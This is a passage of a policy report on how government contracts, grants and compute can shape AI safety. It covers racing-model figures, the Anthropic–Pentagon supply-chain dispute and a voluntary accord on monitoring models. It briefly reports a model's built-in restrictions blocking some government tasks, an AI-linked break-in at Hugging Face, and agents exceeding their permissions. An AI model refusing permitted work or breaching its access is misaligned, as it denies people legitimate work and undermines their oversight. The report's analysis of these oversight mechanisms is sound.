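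Actual contracts are too small to have this effect. Serving the $100 million contract discussed earlier would cost Anthropic less than 0.1% of what it would spend on training, research and its own use of models over the contract's two years, at its early 2026 rate. Anthropic might also take the compute from other customers rather than from research.

Over a longer period, purchases could even speed up research, because the developer can use the profit to buy more chips. Gan's model can't show which effect is larger, because revenue from customers doesn't affect the decisions of the developers in it.

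Government purchases would do more to slow capability research if a rule reserved compute for customers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project that would require developers to use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Developers would then need many more customers, and government purchases could make the rule cheaper to follow.

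The prospect of large future contracts is more likely to speed up a race, because it raises the prize for winning. The effect also depends on who can win the contracts. In Gan's model, the prize is separate from the value that every developer keeps if there is no catastrophe. A contract reserved for the leader adds to the prize, while contracts split equally among developers add to what they all keep.

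The next table compares the two. The middle two rows use Gan's formulas and interpolate between his results, so they are approximate.

| Future contracts or size of prize | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contracts worth 10% of the prize, all for the leader | About 60% | About 17 months | About 77% |
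| The same sum, split equally among the three | About 42% | About 19 months | About 73% |
| Prize three times as large | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Equal contracts slow the race because they reduce how much more a developer earns by winning. A government that wants several suppliers for commercial reasons may therefore get a safety benefit too. But the contracts have to go to existing developers. If they attract a fourth, the extra competition could outweigh the benefit.

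State support would have to be very large to make developers race harder. If leadership in AI is worth $1 trillion, 10% of that is $100 billion, or 500 times the $200 million ceiling of one of the 2025 US defence agreements. Those agreements alone probably have little effect. A credible plan to run a country's armed forces and public services on whichever model comes first could have a much larger effect.

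### Paying for safety

A grant for safety research directly targets how a developer divides compute between safety and capability research, but it too may fund work the developer would have done anyway. The developer can spend the grant on safety as agreed and move its own safety compute to capability research. The grant increases safety research only if the developer must maintain its own safety spending, or if the grant is larger than what the developer would have spent on safety without it.

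Even a real increase in safety work can make developers race harder, because it makes speed less dangerous. In Gan's racing model, raising the share of compute that every developer uses for safety from 5% to 10% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 67.5%, but the share used for capability research rises from 50% to 59%. With a safety share of 25%, the chance of catastrophe is still 54%, and developers use all their remaining compute for capability research.

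Public money could also pay for better safety methods that all developers use. If these made safety research 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if developers kept to their original speed. But developers would respond by moving faster, which would raise the chance to 66% and undo about a quarter of the gain.

A limit on capability research would prevent this response, but safety research would still need compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking that compute from customers with taking it from capability research. This version of the comparison has one regulated developer and measures both options by the services that customers lose.

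Taking compute from capability research delays new models, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up, while taking it from customers does not affect when new models arrive. In the main example, each unit taken from research lowers the danger 25% more than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when the research is finished.

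Where the compute for safety should come from therefore depends on how much of capability research's compute customers can use once the research is finished. If customers would then get more than 63.5% of all compute, it is better to take the compute for safety only from them now. If they would get less, some should come from capability research too. Customers would get 95% if they could use all the freed compute, which is above the threshold, and would stay at 45% if they could use none of it, which is below.

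The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of compute, because taking a little away then causes less delay. Gan notes that at least 73% of one developer's compute spending goes to something other than paying customers, which would make research the source that causes less delay. Anthropic's accounts support this less clearly, because excluding free access for users lowers the share to the two thirds mentioned earlier, which still includes safety research.

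If capability research is held at 50%, taking compute from customers and using more of it for safety early on would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of services. In the racing model, the result is worse even when a quarter of all compute goes to safety, because developers can also speed up. This suggests that a safety grant achieves more when the developer also accepts a limit on capability research.

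All these figures depend on how much protection safety research provides, and Gan points out that nobody has measured this. If safety research were a quarter less productive than the racing scenario assumes, developers would put 95% of their compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 89%. They would race harder because the time gained by waiting would give them less protection.

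## Can public buyers require safety?

A government that can't pass a law limiting capability research can still write safety terms into its own contracts. It decides what to ask for, when to pay and whether to reject a product that fails. But a buyer can use the same powers to demand fewer safeguards, as the US Defense Department did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic.

### What a contract can demand

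A ministry buying an AI agent might specify that the agent must stay within the files and systems it has permission to use. To enforce this, the ministry needs a maximum failure rate and a test. Such tests can catch common faults but can't rule out rare disasters. If an agent gets through n independent trials without a failure, the ministry can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials without a failure. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million, and all of them would have to resemble real work.

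The Defense Department and its cloud suppliers already test each new version of Anthropic's Claude before anyone can use it in operations, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the Anthropic dispute. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests, and it can't alter a model once the department has installed it. A ministry that uses an ordinary cloud service lacks this protection because the developer can replace the model overnight. It needs a contract term that requires enough notice of changes to repeat the tests.

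The developer's duties to report incidents and allow audits continue after the buyer accepts the service, but they may cover too little. The break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's internal tests, so a duty to report faults in a delivered service would not have covered it. A contract could require the developer to report serious incidents anywhere in the company, though the developer might charge more or refuse.

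Security terms have a similar limit. A ministry with a private copy of a model can insist on a secure data centre for that copy, but thieves could still steal the weights from the developer. To prevent that, the developer would have to improve security across the whole company, which costs the same however small the contract is.

The buyer can back up any of these terms by threatening to buy elsewhere. The threat is credible only if a rival can meet the terms and the buyer can move its work without great expense.

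### Conditions on grants and public compute

A grant agreement can take effect before training begins, so it can require tests for dangerous capabilities partway through a training run or limit who may copy the weights. A purchase contract usually comes too late to impose either term.

The conditions are harder to enforce once the ministry has paid. Suppose it pays a $100 million grant in four equal installments, the last after a safety test. If the model fails and the repair would cost $30 million, the developer is better off giving up the last $25 million. If the ministry had held back $40 million, the developer would make the repair, but would have had to finance more of the training itself. A buyer who pays on delivery holds back the whole price until the model passes. The ministry can also demand its grant back, but a developer that has spent the money on chips may be unable to repay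 it.

Public compute gives the state more control during training, because the operator supplies it hour by hour and can stop the job if the developer breaks a condition. South Korea already withdraws chips from teams that fail its evaluations, and it could add a safety test to those evaluations. When training ends, the operator loses most of this control unless the weights stay on its machines until the model passes the safety test.

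### The rules at the end of 2026

US federal rules for buying AI focus more on data and political neutrality than on dangerous behaviour. The General Services Administration (GSA) issued the final version of its contract clause for language models in September 2026. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause took effect on 19 October and applies when government data goes into or comes out of a model that an agency buys through the GSA. Contractors must give notice of incidents and model changes, and prepare to return and delete data. They remain responsible even if another company made the model. The clause is meant to protect government data, so it probably doesn't cover a failure in a developer's own laboratory that doesn't involve such data.

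A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office (OMB) requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, agencies should make compliance a condition of eligibility and payment, and be able to end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. In October 2026 the Defense Department gave its buyers standard wording for these terms. Agencies could use similar terms to enforce a rule against AI agents that exceed their permissions.

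An earlier OMB memo, from April 2025, comes closer to a safety rule. It requires agencies to test AI before using it as a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, and to keep monitoring it afterwards. These requirements apply to the agency, not the seller. The memo exempts national security systems.

Defence contracts have moved towards fewer restrictions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Under such a term, the developer can't forbid a use that the law allows.

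EU law already imposes some of the duties that an American buyer would have to negotiate. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, report serious incidents and protect them against theft, whoever their customers are. The European Commission also offers public buyers model contract clauses on risk management, human oversight and audits, but buyers don't have to use them. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European defence ministry would still have to negotiate its own terms for those systems.

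### Anthropic and the Department of War

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and in July Anthropic received one of the defence agreements described earlier. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select and attack targets by itself.

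In autumn 2025 the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, discussed adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The company refused publicly on 26 February.

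The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the department and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

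Negotiations continued for a while, and on 4 March Emil Michael, the official handling them, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported in April that a California judge was blocking the wider ban, while the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had declined to pause the other designation. The final rulings were also split. The last column below draws on the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

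| Question | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create a supply chain risk under the law in question? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | The court struck down that designation and the wider bans | The department may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it |

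Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the rulings can stand together because the second law defines a supply chain risk more broadly. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which a three-judge panel had decided two to one. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The request was still pending then, and the exclusion remained in force.

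### Each side's case

The department argued that a military can't rely on a tool whose supplier might object during an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the prohibitions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. A department spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a local news site. On this account, the dispute was about who decides how the military uses Claude.

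In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to an essential supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also said that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. He also told the department that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the disputed operation.

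The courts disagreed about how much Anthropic could interfere. The California court found that the two prohibitions existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the department asked Claude to do. By the time of the appeal, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after installation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's control over training. It noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped some government tasks, and thought Anthropic could train its contractual limits into later models. The California court had examined one case of blocked tasks, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the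 problem.

The appeals court held that training a model to refuse tasks can count as "manipulating" it, even without bad intent. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court focused on what a supplier does to a product's function, not why. Judge Karen Henderson disagreed. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her as saying that contractors must now accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a security threat.

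Under either ruling, the department can choose a supplier that accepts its terms. The rulings differ on whether it can also bar a company that refuses those terms from other contractors' defence work. If the appeal ruling stands, a developer takes a legal risk when it trains safeguards into a model that the military uses. It could avoid the risk by making a separate military version with fewer safeguards, but then it would have another set of weights to protect. Claude Gov already lacks the commercial version's ability to intervene when it detects harmful activity.

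### When leverage is real

A developer will accept a costly safety term only if losing the contract would cost it more. The $100 million contract discussed at the start would leave Anthropic about $66 million after serving costs, partner fees and marketing. If the company had no other use for the chips, it would accept safety terms that cost up to $66 million. If a bank would pay the same price for the same capacity, Anthropic would lose nothing by refusing, so it would reject any costly term. Anthropic is closer to the second case as long as demand exceeds the supply of compute.

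Governments can gain leverage by making the same demand together. Suppose better security for a developer's model weights costs $200 million. A single ministry with a $100 million contract couldn't get the developer to pay for it, but four such ministries could, because their contracts would total $400 million. This assumes that the developer can't easily replace them with private customers. A young company that depends on one public contract is easier to influence, though it may not be able to afford the safeguards.

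Competition among suppliers strengthens a buyer's position, whatever terms it wants. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors and that none had raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo. A buyer that wanted stricter terms could use competition in the same way if at least one capable developer could meet them.

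The department's threat also went well beyond its own spending because it affected Anthropic's business with other contractors. Anthropic gave the court evidence that customers could cancel business worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but kept both prohibitions. It listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report. Few developers could afford to refuse such a large customer.

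Government approval can be worth more to a developer than the contract. Before the dispute, Anthropic had obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and high-level security authorisations for its cloud service. Banks and hospitals may treat such approvals as evidence of quality. Governments could therefore influence even developers that earn little from public contracts by making safety tests a condition of approval.

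Anthropic's next federal deal suggests that the company values government customers for more than their immediate revenue. On 27 October 2026, a month after losing the appeal, it agreed with the GSA to give public bodies a 40% discount with no minimum purchase. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reports the company's estimate that this could save the government $1 billion, which implies payments of about $1.5 billion over an unspecified period. The deal also weakens the department's threat, because one part of the government was seeking to use Claude more while another was removing it.

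### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its commitments. Each company agreed to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways
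- have an internal team check that these controls work and fix any problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work.

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards, but the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

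None of the four commitments makes federal purchases, grants or computing time depend on compliance, and the accord isn't legally enforceable. Anthropic signed it four days after losing its appeal, and the department's exclusion stayed in place.

The accord may still have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that voluntary commitments can shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that didn't sign. The accord also says that turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology develops.

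Agencies could use the accord sooner by asking bidders for the outside auditor's report and making payment depend on it, as they already may for political neutrality. The six companies have already promised to pay for such audits, so the extra cost would be small and even a buyer with little leverage might get bidders to agree. The requirement would not conflict with the Defense Department's "any lawful use" term, because an audit checks the developer's controls without limiting what the department does with the model.
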